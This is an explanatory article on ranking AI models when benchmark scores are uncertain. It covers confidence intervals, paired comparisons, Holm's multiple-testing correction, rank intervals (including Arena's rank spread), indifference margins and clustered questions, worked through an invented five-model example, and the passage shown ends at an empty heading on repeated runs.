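# Ranking AI models when benchmark scores are uncertain

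## What a leaderboard rank estimates and why it is uncertain

A leaderboard lists AI models in order of their scores on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of test items and a rule for marking the answers. Developers cite these ranks when they release a model, and buyers and researchers use them to choose between models. A score is usually an average, such as the share of items a model gets right, and another set of items of the same kind would have produced a slightly different average. If two models have close scores, the new set might also have reversed their order. Methods for ranking under uncertainty estimate which parts of the order would stay the same with different items and which are due to chance.

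### Scores as estimates

A benchmark of 500 questions contains a small fraction of the questions its makers could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the benchmark's questions as a random draw from an unseen "super-population" of possible questions. A model's average on the benchmark estimates its underlying score, which is its average over that whole population.

Most benchmarks don't meet the assumption that items are drawn at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that only 17.1% used random sampling for any of their items, and 7.0% used it alone. An interval computed under Miller's assumption accounts for random variation in which items were drawn, but not for bias in how the benchmark's makers chose them.

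Someone might also care only about the 500 questions themselves. A February 2026 paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy (performance on the questions in the set) from generalized accuracy (performance on the wider universe of similar questions). Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they allow for the selection of the questions, so two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Anyone who uses a leaderboard to pick a model for other work needs generalized accuracy. Its uncertainty depends on what counts as one observation, which could be a question, a subject area or a wording of the prompt. The simplest choice is a question.

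In an invented example, five models, A to E, each answer the same 500 questions once. The standard error of a score is how much it would typically vary over repeated draws of 500 questions. For right-or-wrong answers, it equals √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the score and n is the number of questions. A scores 79.2%, so its standard error is √(0.792 × 0.208/500), or 1.82 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score, so A's runs from 75.6% to 82.8%.

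| Model | Right answers | Score | Standard error (points) | Score ± one standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 396 | 79.2% | 1.82 | 77.4 to 81.0 | 75.6 to 82.8 |
| B | 394 | 78.8% | 1.83 | 77.0 to 80.6 | 75.2 to 82.4 |
| C | 387 | 77.4% | 1.87 | 75.5 to 79.3 | 73.7 to 81.1 |
| D | 370 | 74.0% | 1.96 | 72.0 to 76.0 | 70.2 to 77.8 |
| E | 340 | 68.0% | 2.09 | 65.9 to 70.1 | 63.9 to 72.1 |

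The 95% means that if someone repeatedly drew 500 fresh questions and computed an interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain A's underlying score. Statisticians call this rate the interval's coverage.

The formula relies on a normal approximation that becomes less accurate as benchmarks get smaller. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated evaluations with known underlying scores and found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. The worst case is a model that gets every question right, because its standard error is zero and its interval has no width. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson's interval, a formula for proportions that avoids this problem, or a Bayesian equivalent. With 500 questions and scores between 68% and 80%, the choice makes little difference. Wilson's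 interval for A runs from 75.4% to 82.5%.

### Error bars and what researchers report

Many charts show a shorter bar, which extends one standard error either side of the score and contains the underlying score only about 68% of the time. Arawjo (2026) complains in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* that viewers read these bars as near-certain, and that AI labs, when they plot error bars at all, nearly always plot this kind and often leave them unlabelled. The conference author checklist reproduced in *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) accepts one-standard-error bars if the paper states what they are. Under the same checklist, authors who have not verified that their errors are normally distributed should preferably report a two-standard-error bar as such, rather than as a 96% confidence interval. Miller suggests printing the standard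 error in parentheses under each score. Unlike an unlabelled bar, a labelled number in a table does little harm, because a reader can double it.

The choice of interval changes how A and D compare visually. Their short bars, 77.4 to 81.0 and 72.0 to 76.0, have clear space between them, but their 95% intervals overlap by about two points. Neither observation settles whether A is better. If two independent scores have equal standard errors and their short bars just touch, the scores are two standard errors apart. The standard error of their difference is √2 times that of either score, so the z-score (the difference divided by its standard error) is about 1.4. Two equally good models would produce a difference at least that large about 16% of the time. When two 95% intervals just touch, z is about 2.8 and the probability is about 0.6%. Space between short bars can therefore be weak evidence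 of a difference, and 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is real and detectable.

Most benchmark papers report no error bars. In a review by Bean and colleagues, 29 experts read 445 papers from six leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences and found that 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) opens with this figure. It includes papers with any error estimate, whether or not the method was suitable. The figure is also somewhat uncertain, because agreement on the 46 papers that two reviewers coded independently averaged 0.52 across the questions, where 1 would be perfect. The review stops at 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review, so it doesn't show how often labs' own reports now include error estimates.

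### Ranks as statements about all the models

A model's true rank is one plus the number of models whose underlying score is strictly higher. If A and B had equal underlying scores and the other three scored lower, both would hold true rank 1 and the next model would hold rank 3. Under the more general formula in *csranks*, a guide to statistical software for ranks (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024), tied models can take the smallest rank open to them, the largest, or any value between. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) assigns each tied model all the tied places, here 1 and 2, and counts an interval for its rank as correct only if it contains them all. The treatment of ties matters in practice because more data cannot break a true tie. If two models have equal underlying scores, chance decides which one comes out ahead, whether the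 benchmark has 500 questions or 50,000.

Because the definition counts other models, a model's rank can change even when its score doesn't. For example, adding a strong new model moves every model below it down one place. A model with a precise score can also have an uncertain rank if other models score close to it. A has the smallest standard error of the five, but two models have scores close to its own. E's rank is the most certain, despite its having the largest standard error, because it scores six points below the next-lowest model.

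Researchers often compare two complete rankings of the same models with Kendall's tau. It is the number of pairs of models that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Identical rankings give 1 and reversed rankings give −1. Five models make ten pairs, so swapping adjacent models A and B leaves nine pairs in agreement and one in disagreement, and tau is 0.8. Tau weights every pair equally. On a leaderboard of 100 models, which has 4,950 pairs, swapping the top two lowers tau by only about 0.0004, so two rankings can have a tau close to 1 but different top models.

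### Comparing two models on the same questions

The models in the example answered the same questions, so they can be compared more precisely than their separate scores allow. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates why with an exam analogy. When two candidates sit exams from different years, the one with the higher mark may have had the easier exam, which is not possible if both sit the same one.

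The cruder method treats the scores of A and D as independent. The variance of their difference is then the sum of their variances, so its standard error is √(1.82² + 1.96²), or 2.67 points. The gap is 5.2 points, which gives a z of about 1.95, just short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the conventional 5% level.

A paired comparison uses the difference between A and D on each question, which is +1 where only A is right, −1 where only D is right, and 0 where both are right or both are wrong. Suppose they differ on 80 of the 500 questions, with only A right on 53 and only D right on 27. The average difference is still 26/500, or 5.2 points. Its variance per question is 80/500 − 0.052², about 0.157, and dividing by 500 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.77 points. Now z is about 2.9, and the 95% interval for the gap runs from 1.7 to 8.7 points. McNemar's test, the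 standard test for paired right-or-wrong data, gives about the same z with less calculation. It ignores the 420 questions on which the results match and compares the 53–27 split with what a fair coin would produce, giving (53 − 27)/√80, again about 2.9.

The gain comes from the last term in the formula for the variance of a difference:

Var(A − D) = Var(A) + Var(D) − 2 Cov(A, D)

The covariance is large when the two models tend to get the same questions wrong. If A's and D's errors were independent, the two models would differ on about 180 questions at these scores instead of 80. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of real models on a public leaderboard and found that the unpaired formula required a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one to detect the same gap. The ratio for A and D is similar, at about 2.3.

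Published tables rarely include the question-by-question results that pairing requires. Without them, readers can use Wang's rule of thumb, drawn from millions of such results, that on right-or-wrong benchmarks the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to the standard error of one model's own score. In the example, the standard error of the paired difference is 1.77 points and that of A's score is 1.82. By that rule, A's lead of 0.4 points over B is about a fifth of a standard error, and its lead of 1.8 points over C is about one. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two models scoring near 50% must differ by about 12 points for the gap to be significant without pairing, and by about 8 points with it.

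The rule is an observed pattern and can fail. Two nearly identical models may differ on so few questions that their paired standard error is tiny, even though each differs widely from a third model. Wang points out that one error bar per model therefore cannot, in general, represent paired uncertainty. Miller recommends publishing a supplementary table of paired differences, with their standard errors and the correlations between the models' scores.

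### Ten pairs at once

Ranking five models implies ten claims that one model is better than another. For each claim, an analyst can compute a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the two models were equal. Accepting every claim with a p-value below 0.05 carries a 5% risk of a false finding for each pair that is actually tied. If all five models were equal and the ten tests were independent, the probability of at least one false finding, called the family-wise error rate, would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The tests share models, so the exact rate differs, but it cannot exceed 50%. The risk grows quickly with the number of models, since 20 models make 190 pairs.

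The crudest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so each of the ten pairs needs a p-value of 0.005 or less to be declared different. *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a less strict rule. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9, and so on up to 0.05. It declares each pair different until it reaches a p-value above its threshold, then leaves that pair and all the remaining ones unsettled.

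The relaxed thresholds still keep the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. Suppose that k of the ten pairs are truly tied. When the procedure first makes a false finding, it can have passed at most the 10 − k genuine differences, so the threshold at that step is at most 0.05/k. The probability that any of the k tied pairs has a p-value that small is at most k × 0.05/k, which is 5%. This argument does not require the tests to be independent, which matters when models are scored on the same questions. Holm's rule also accepts every finding that Bonferroni's accepts and sometimes more, so *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results* (Aickin and Gensler, 1996) calls it "uniformly better".

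The paired p-value for A and D is about 0.003, which is below the strictest threshold of 0.005, so their difference remains significant after correction regardless of the results for the other nine pairs. With the unpaired p-value of 0.052, the difference would not have been significant even without correction.

Intervals raise the same problem. Each interval in the table above has marginal coverage, meaning that it contains its model's underlying score 95% of the time. All five intervals contain their models' scores at once only 77% of the time if the scores are independent, and possibly as little as 75% if they are not. Simultaneous coverage at 95% means that all the intervals are right at once in 95% of repetitions, which requires wider intervals. Neuhof and Benjamini stress that the difference matters to someone who looks at the ranking before picking a model to examine. Marginal coverage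 gives no guarantee for a model picked that way, but simultaneous coverage holds for any choice.

### Three questions about an order

How much correction a ranking needs depends on what its user wants to know, and Chetverikov and colleagues provide separate procedures for three aims.

A buyer who wants only the best model needs a set of candidates built to include the truly best one with 95% probability. If the models perform similarly, the set may hold several. The developer of D may want to know D's rank, which takes four comparisons, one with each other model. Holm's first threshold is then 0.05/4, or 0.0125, provided that the developer chose D before seeing the results. A leaderboard's publisher makes the most demanding claim, because a published order ranks every model at once. That claim involves all ten pairs and requires simultaneous coverage, so the range of possible ranks for D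 can be wider than the range its developer would find from the same 500 answers.

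## Rank intervals from score intervals and pairwise tests

A rank interval is the range of ranks for a model that are consistent with the data. One way to build it is to check which models' score intervals overlap, using only the scores and error bars a leaderboard already publishes. Another is to test each pair of models and count the significant differences. When question-by-question results are available, pairwise tests usually give narrower rank intervals.

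### Arena's overlap rule

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into a Bradley–Terry rating for each model, with a confidence interval. Its leaderboard shows a raw rank, which is the model's place in order of score, and a "rank spread" that runs from a best rank to a worst rank:

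best rank = 1 + number of other models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

A model's best rank is the one it would hold if its true score were at the top of its interval and every other model's true score were at the bottom of its own. Its worst rank is the one it would hold if the reverse were true.

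The rule works on any set of score intervals, including those of the five invented models. A's interval runs from 75.6% to 82.8%. No other interval lies entirely above it, so A's best rank is 1. B, C and D all have upper endpoints above 75.6%, so A's worst rank is 4. B and C also get ranks 1–4. D's interval overlaps all the others, so D gets ranks 1–5. E's interval ends at 72.1%, below the intervals of A, B and C but not D's, so E gets ranks 4–5.

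Until November 2025, Arena's main rank was one plus the number of significantly better models, which is the same number as today's best rank. Under that rule, A, B, C and D would all have ranked first and E fourth. Cherry AI's *Model Leaderboard*, an automated copy of Arena's table from 25 June 2025, lists at least four models in third place, with scores from 1422 to 1428. If every interval contained its model's true score, the old rule never ranked a model below its true rank, but it could rank one too high. A wider interval could only improve a model's own rank, so a new model with few votes had an advantage over an equally good model with many.

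Arena announced the change in an LMArena blog post dated 14 November 2025. It said it made the change because the new rankings are "more interpretable" and reflect statistical uncertainty more accurately, and it credited suggestions from the site's community. The scores and their intervals stayed the same. By March 2026, Arena's help page listed the rank and the rank spread as separate columns, so readers now see both the best estimate of the order and its uncertainty.

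Arena adds that two models are tied if their rank spreads overlap, but score intervals are a better way to compare a particular pair, because rank spreads can overlap even when score intervals don't. In the example, A's spread of 1–4 and E's of 4–5 share rank 4, although A's score interval lies wholly above E's. A can be fourth only if D beats it, and E can be fourth only if it beats D, so they can't both happen when A is above E. The real leaderboard has a similar case. Cherry AI's *Model Rankings*, a copy from 11 February 2026, gives grok-4.1-thinking a spread of 4–7 and grok-4.1 a spread of 5–10. These spreads overlap, but grok-4.1's best rank of 5 means that four models' score intervals lie wholly above its own, and grok-4.1-thinking is one of those four because it has the fourth-highest lower endpoint on the board.

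### How strict the overlap rule is

For a single pair, the overlap rule is much stricter than a test at the 5% level. Two independent 95% intervals of equal width stop overlapping only when z reaches about 2.77, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.006.

The overlap rule is even stricter when the models answer the same questions, because it ignores pairing. The intervals of A and D would separate only if their scores were about 7.4 points apart, which is 4.2 times the paired standard error of 1.77 points. Their actual gap of 5.2 points is clear evidence of a difference in a paired test, but under the overlap rule D could still be the best of the five models.

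This strictness does not guarantee that the whole table is correct. All the rank spreads are correct if every score interval contains its true score. As before, intervals with only marginal coverage guarantee this just 75% of the time for five models, and this lower bound falls as more models are added. The true error rate is lower than the bound suggests, because a score can fall outside its interval without changing any rank. If five models are equally good and their scores are independent and equally precise, the overlap rule wrongly separates at least one pair about 4% of the time. With 20 such models, it does so about 38% of the time.

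The usage example in *Arena-Rank*, the code behind LMArena's leaderboard, computes 95% intervals. If the 95% level applies to each model separately, there is no 95% guarantee that all the rank spreads contain the true ranks. A publisher can restore that guarantee by dividing the 5% error rate among the models, using 99% intervals for five models or 99.75% intervals for 20, but this makes the rank spreads wider.

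### Counting significant differences

Pairwise testing replaces overlap with direct evidence about each difference. Neuhof and Benjamini describe the following procedure, given here with rank 1 as the best:

1. For every ordered pair of models, compute a one-sided p-value for the hypothesis that the first model is no better than the second. Five models give 20 such tests.
2. Apply Holm's correction to all 20 p-values together, at the 5% level.
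3. Set each model's best rank to one plus the number of models significantly better than it. Set its worst rank to the total number of models minus the number significantly worse than it.

Holm's correction keeps the probability of any false finding at or below 5%. If there are none, every model counted as better or worse than another truly is, so all the rank intervals are correct at once, and the intervals of tied models include every rank they share.

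We add a few more invented results to the example. D and E differ on 100 questions, with only D right on 65 and only E right on 35. B and D differ on 80, with only B right on 52 and only D right on 28. As before, only A is right on 53 questions and only D on 27 when those two are compared. E is far below A, B and C, with very small p-values. There are no clear differences among A, B and C, or between C and D.

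Holm's procedure starts with the smallest p-values, which are those for A, B and C over E. All three pass. The next three comparisons are closer:

| Comparison | Split | z | One-sided p-value | Holm's threshold | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D over E | 65–35 | 3.00 | 0.0013 | 0.05/17 = 0.0029 | D is better |
| A over D | 53–27 | 2.91 | 0.0018 | 0.05/16 = 0.0031 | A is better |
| B over D | 52–28 | 2.68 | 0.0036 | 0.05/15 = 0.0033 | Unsettled |

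The procedure stops at the comparison of B with D, so it finds five significant differences: A, B, C and D are each better than E, and A is better than D. No model is significantly better than A and two are significantly worse, so A's interval is 1–3. B and C are each better only than E, so their intervals are 1–4. D has one model above it and one below, so its interval is 2–4. E, which is worse than all four others, can only be rank 5. An exact binomial test, which avoids the normal approximation behind z, gives the same five results.

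A one-question difference between the splits for A and B decides whether D can rank second. How the analyst sets up the tests can matter as much. Ten two-sided tests, one for each unordered pair, would have separated B from D, because the two-sided p-value of 0.007 is below Holm's threshold of 0.01 at that step. But Holm's proof for two-sided tests establishes a limit only on the risk of calling a tied pair different, and a rank interval can also be wrong if a test gets the direction of a difference wrong. Chetverikov and colleagues therefore require control of the "mixed directional" error rate, the probability of making either mistake. Testing both directions of every pair controls this rate but requires more tests.

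The same counting works for any data that give a difference and its standard error for each pair of models. Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, point out that such data include preference votes like Arena's.

### Intervals for one model and for all

The 20-test procedure limits the risk of error across the whole table. Someone who wants the rank of only one model, chosen before seeing the results, can use a less demanding version that Neuhof and Benjamini credit to a 2013 technical report by Holm. For D, this version applies Holm's correction to the four tests of whether another model is better than D, allowing a 2.5% error rate, and does the same for the four tests of whether another model is worse. The risk that the interval misses D's true rank is then at most 5%.

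The strictest threshold in this version is 0.025/4, or 0.00625, compared with 0.0025 when all 20 tests form one family. The test of B over D now passes, so D's rank interval shrinks from 2–4 to 3–4. A separate calculation for B shrinks its interval from 1–4 to 1–3.

| Model | Arena's old rank | Arena's rank spread | Paired tests, all models at once | Paired tests, one model at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
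| A | 1 | 1–4 | 1–3 | 1–3 |
| B | 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–3 |
| C | 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| D | 1 | 1–5 | 2–4 | 3–4 |
| E | 4 | 4–5 | 5 | 5 |

The last column has only marginal coverage, so it is valid for a single row chosen in advance. Al Mohamad, Goeman and van Zwet (2018), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Ranks With Application to Ranking Institutions*, point out that Holm's method is therefore not enough to compare a whole group of institutions.

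Even the intervals for one model tend to be wider than necessary. In simulations by Neuhof and Benjamini, these intervals contained the true rank 98.4% of the time on average when some models were tied and 99.9% of the time when none were. Intervals from a simple bootstrap contained the true rank far less often when there were ties.

Simultaneous rank intervals also show which models could hold a given place. As Al Mohamad and colleagues note, the candidates for best are the models whose intervals start at 1, and the candidates for second are those whose intervals include 2. All these sets hold together at the same confidence level. In the example, the candidates for best are A, B and C under paired tests, and Arena's rule adds D. Al Mohamad and colleagues also propose measuring rankability, the share of pairs whose true scores differ. The 20-test procedure separated five of the ten pairs,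 so rankability is at least 50%, with 95% confidence.

### Critical values for the whole table

Holm's correction does not use the dependence between the tests. Other methods calculate how large the biggest gap in the table would be by chance.

Al Mohamad and colleagues use Tukey's honest significant difference test for this. If all the models were equally good, the largest z-score among all pairs of scores would exceed the test's critical value only 5% of the time. The method declares a pair different if its z-score exceeds that value, then counts the better and worse models as before. When the scores are about equally precise, the critical value is 2.73 for five models and 3.54 for 20. Arena's overlap rule in effect uses 2.77 for any number of models, so it is adequate for five independent scores but too lenient for 20.

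The method assumes that the scores are independent and normally distributed, with known standard errors. Al Mohamad and colleagues designed it for institutions such as hospitals, which treat different patients, but models on a benchmark usually answer the same questions. If an analyst ignores the shared questions and uses unpaired standard errors, the z-score for D over E is only 2.1, and the method gives the same rank intervals as Arena's rule.

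These intervals have exactly 95% simultaneous coverage if all the true scores are equal. If some scores differ, coverage is higher, so the intervals are wider than necessary. Al Mohamad and colleagues show how to narrow them by assuming that no two models are exactly tied. That assumption is hard to defend for near-identical versions of one model.

In 2024, Mogstad, Romano, Shaikh and Wilhelm published a method that allows for dependence between scores. Chetverikov and colleagues, who include all four, describe its steps in the guide to the csranks software. The software estimates the variances of the scores and the covariances between them. It then simulates many sets of random errors with those variances and covariances, and records the largest standardized difference between any two models in each set. The 95th percentile of these maximums is the critical value. For the rank of a single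 model, the software takes the maximum only over comparisons involving that model, which lowers the critical value and gives a marginal interval.

A step-down version can then separate more pairs. It sets aside the pairs already separated, recalculates the critical value for the rest, and repeats until no more pairs pass. In the example, suppose the five scores have similar variances and similar correlations with one another. The first critical value is again about 2.73, but the z-scores now come from paired differences. A, B, C and D over E all pass, as does A over D, but B over D falls just short with a z-score of about 2.7. With the separated pairs removed, the critical value falls below 2.6 and B over D passes. D's interval becomes 3–4 and B's becomes 1–3, this time with a guarantee for the whole table.

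The bootstrap method's guarantee is asymptotic, meaning that it becomes accurate as the number of questions grows, and it relies on roughly normal errors and good covariance estimates. Holm's correction with exact p-values is safer for small benchmarks. Chetverikov and colleagues describe an exact method for polls in which each respondent picks one of several parties. It compares two parties using only the respondents who chose one of them, and calculates the p-value from a binomial distribution. The exact McNemar test does the same for two models, using only the questions that one model answered correctly and the other did not. If the questions are independent draws, applying Holm's correction to these p-values gives valid rank intervals for any number of questions.

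These guarantees all assume that the analyst calculates the intervals once, on a number of questions fixed in advance, as Khosravi and Huo (2026) note in *Rank Confidence Sequences*. They therefore do not cover an analyst who recomputes the intervals as results arrive and stops when the order looks clear.

### Differences large enough to matter

With enough data, a test can detect a difference too small for any user to care about. Neuhof and Benjamini found this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across 57 subjects. They compared 15 models on 100 questions per subject, each asked with 100 prompt wordings, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, even middle-ranked models with very similar scores got rank intervals containing a single rank.

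Neuhof and Benjamini propose an indifference margin, the largest difference that a user would treat as unimportant. The analyst then tests whether one model is better than another by more than the margin, rather than whether it is better at all. With a margin of two percentage points, the MMLU rank intervals overlapped again. The analyst should set the margin from knowledge of the application before seeing the results. If the margin has to be chosen from the data, they recommend choosing it on one part of the data and testing on another, or reserving part of the permitted error rate for the choice.

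A two-point margin changes the results of the five-model example considerably. A leads D by 5.2 points, which is 3.2 points more than the margin. Dividing that excess by the paired standard error of 1.77 gives a z-score of 1.8, far too low to pass Holm's correction. D's lead over E also fails the correction, with a z-score of 2.0. If the paired standard errors for the other comparisons with E are about two points, A, B and C still beat E by more than the margin. The rank intervals are then 1–4 for A, B and C, 1–5 for D and 4–5 for E. These match Arena's rank spreads, but here they are wide because small differences do not count, not because the method ignored the pairing.

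Failing to show that a gap exceeds two points does not show that the gap is smaller than that. A leads B by 0.4 points with a paired standard error of about 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from roughly −3.1 to 3.9 and includes gaps well over two points in both directions. To claim that A and B are practically equivalent, the whole interval would need to lie between −2 and 2. If the observed gap stayed at 0.4, this would take about 2,400 questions instead of 500.

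### Why tiers depend on the rule

Leaderboards sometimes group models into tiers whose members count as tied. This is complicated because "not separated", unlike "equal", is not a transitive relation. In the example, the 20-test procedure does not separate A from B or B from D, but it does separate A from D. Similarly, in Arena's February 2026 scores, the interval for gemini-3-flash overlaps the intervals for both grok-4.1-thinking and grok-4.1, but those two intervals do not overlap each other.

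More data can remove such cases by separating more pairs, but an indifference margin can create them even when the true scores are known exactly. With a two-point margin, for example, a model with a true score of 78.5% counts as equivalent to models at 80% and 77%, but those two are three points apart and do not count as equivalent to each other.

A tier rule therefore has to decide where B and C belong. All of the following groupings use the same five findings from the 20-test procedure:

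| Rule | Tiers |
|---|---|
| Start with the highest-scoring model, group it with every model not separated from it, then repeat with the rest | A, B, C / D / E |
| Do the same, starting with the lowest-scoring model | A / B, C, D / E |
| Draw a line only where every model above it is separated from every model below it | A, B, C, D / E |

Depending on the rule, a developer could truthfully report that A is alone in the top tier, shares it with two models, or shares it with three. The choice of rule affects this result more than a few benchmark questions would.

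Khosravi and Huo define tiers so that each tier number at least has a precise meaning. A model's tier is one more than the length of the longest chain of significant differences above it. No model is significantly better than A, B or C, so all three are in tier 1. A is significantly better than D, which puts D in tier 2, and D is significantly better than E, which puts E in tier 3. If the findings are correct, a model's true rank is at least as large as its tier number, so E's true rank is third or lower. There may still be no significant difference between two models in different tiers, as with B and D here.

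A publisher can show overlapping groups instead of assigning each model to one tier. Here the groups would be A, B and C; B, C and D; and E alone. Two models share a group only if the tests did not separate them, so the display preserves all five findings.

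## Which sources of variation the uncertainty includes

In the five-model example, the pairwise tests use standard errors calculated with each question as one observation. An observation could also be a subject, a prompt wording, a repeated run or a whole task. Each choice means treating one feature of the benchmark as a sample from a larger population and holding the other features fixed. The same scores can therefore give narrow or wide rank intervals, depending on the choice.

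### Fifteen models on MMLU

Neuhof and Benjamini compared several of these choices in their MMLU study of 15 models, 57 subjects and 100 prompt wordings. They drew the 100 questions per subject at random, so every subject had equal weight. For each pair of models, their test statistic is

t = d̄ / (s/√n)

where d̄ is the average difference between the two models, s is the standard deviation of the difference across observations, and n is the number of observations.

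The numerator is the same for every choice. Because the groups are equal in size, averaging 57 subject averages or 100 wording averages gives the same result as averaging all 570,000 answers. Only s and n change. Suppose, with invented standard deviations, that one model leads another by 2 points:

| One observation | Population the result applies to | n | s (points) | Standard error (points) | t |
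|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An answer | These subjects, questions and wordings only | 570,000 | 54.7 | 0.07 | 28 |
| A wording, averaged over all questions | New wordings of the same questions | 100 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 13 |
| A subject, averaged over its questions and wordings | New subjects and their questions, with the same wordings | 57 | 6.0 | 0.79 | 2.5 |

With 15 models, the strictest Holm threshold for one model's rank interval is a t of about 3.0 when subjects are the observations. The 2-point lead easily passes the test in the first two rows but fails it in the third.

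The real results followed this pattern. With answers as observations, nearly all the models separated, and the result was similar with wordings. With subjects as observations, the rank intervals overlapped, and three different models could have held fourth place. Neuhof and Benjamini then checked whether wordings separated the models only because there were more wordings than subjects. They drew 57 of the 100 wordings at random, recalculated the intervals and got consistent results. They concluded that the differences between models vary more across subjects than across wordings.

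Wording can still be a problem on a leaderboard that uses only one. In the invented example, the standard error in the wording test is small because the test averages over 100 wordings. With a single wording, the 2-point lead would be only 1.3 times the standard deviation across wordings, and no one could tell this from the leaderboard's data.

The test on individual answers is the hardest to justify because it treats 100 wordings of one question as if they were as informative as 100 separate questions. Neuhof and Benjamini say that the test supports conclusions only about the evaluation set and would generally understate uncertainty about anything beyond that set.

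They also ranked the models within single subjects, where there were 100 questions and 100 wordings, so the sample size was the same whether questions or wordings were the observations. Differences between models varied more across questions than across wordings. With questions as observations, the models formed several distinct groups in clinical knowledge, but almost all of them were indistinguishable in virology.

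Neuhof and Benjamini classed 27 subjects, including virology, as uninformative because in each one at least 14 of the 15 models could have ranked in the top three. In a further analysis, they ranked the models on only the other 30 subjects. They kept the overall error rate at 5% by using 30% of it for choosing the subjects and 70% for the ranking. This ranking applies only to subjects on which the models differ, so it can exaggerate how much the choice of model matters for a typical subject.

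### Questions that share a source

Questions can also come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage or several variants of one problem. If a model tends to get a whole cluster right or wrong, each extra question in the cluster adds little information. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between results on questions from the same cluster. The variance of the score is the value from the usual formula multiplied by this factor, and the standard error is multiplied by the factor's square root.

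Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a benchmark that generates many variants of school mathematics problems from templates. One small mathematics model answered 100 problems at a time, drawn from between 10 and 100 templates:

| Templates × variants | Standard deviation of the score (points) | Coverage of usual 95% interval | Coverage when resampling whole templates |
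|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 2.65 | 99% | 98% |
| 50 × 2 | 3.88 | 92% | 97% |
| 20 × 5 | 6.62 | 69% | 93% |
| 10 × 10 | 9.24 | 51% | 85% |

The usual interval stayed about 13.5 points wide in every row, although the true variation more than tripled. With ρ at about 0.74, the design effect for ten variants per template is 7.7, so the 100 problems gave about as much information as 13 independent ones. Multiplying the usual standard error of 3.4 points by √7.7 gives 9.4 points, close to the 9.2 that Qiu observed.

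The last column shows a standard remedy, a bootstrap that redraws whole templates instead of single problems. It works well with 50 templates but poorly with ten, because a few clusters give little information about how much clusters vary. Qiu found the extreme case on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software tasks from 12 code repositories. When all the sampled tasks came from one repository, every redraw returned that repository, and the intervals never contained the true score. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar weakness in clustered standard errors, the formula-based version of this remedy that Miller recommends. In their small simulated benchmarks, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage.

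Qiu's alternative is to estimate ρ from other data, such as a pilot or earlier models' results, and widen the usual interval by the square root of the design effect. For scores based on single attempts, this brought coverage on the concentrated samples to 93–98%. For rankings, the relevant ρ is the correlation within a cluster of the differences between two models' scores, which Qiu did not measure. It may be lower, because a hard template can lower both models' scores without changing the gap between them.

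Correlation within a group does not always call for wider intervals. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Qiu grouped the problems by subject and difficulty and found a ρ of 0.40. The usual intervals contained the true score only 58% of the time when the mix of groups changed from sample to sample, but 99% of the time when the mix was fixed. Likewise, if a user's work covers MMLU's subjects in the same proportions as the benchmark, variation between subjects is not a source of error, and questions within subjects are the right unit of observation. If the work might involve other subjects, the wider intervals are appropriate.

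### Very small benchmarks

Uncertainty intervals can be unreliable when a benchmark has few questions, even if the questions are independent. Bowyer and colleagues simulated benchmarks of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions and found that intervals based on a normal approximation were too narrow for both single scores and paired differences. Bootstrap intervals also had low coverage on small samples. On a real tool-use benchmark with 20 questions, some normal-approximation intervals extended past 100%.

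The Bayesian intervals that Bowyer and colleagues recommend had close to the stated coverage at every size. The main simulations favoured these intervals somewhat, because they drew the true scores from the distribution that the Bayesian analysis assumed. With other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the normal ones.

An exact test avoids the approximation, but a tiny benchmark can still establish little. With five models and 20 one-sided tests, Holm's first threshold is 0.0025. A model that wins eight questions and loses none against another model has a p-value of 0.5⁸, or 0.0039, which is too high, so it needs nine wins and no losses. On a 20-question benchmark that is a lead of 45 percentage points, and unless at least one model leads another by that much, every model's rank interval is 1–5.

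Some benchmarks in use still have only tens of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* describes an index that averages three benchmarks of 66, 124 and 132 tasks, with three attempts at each task. By Wang's rule of thumb, with one attempt per task, two models scoring near 50% on the 66-task benchmark would have to differ by about 12 points to be told apart. Three attempts at each task reduce that figure, but by less than one attempt at each of 198 different tasks would.

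### Repeated runs

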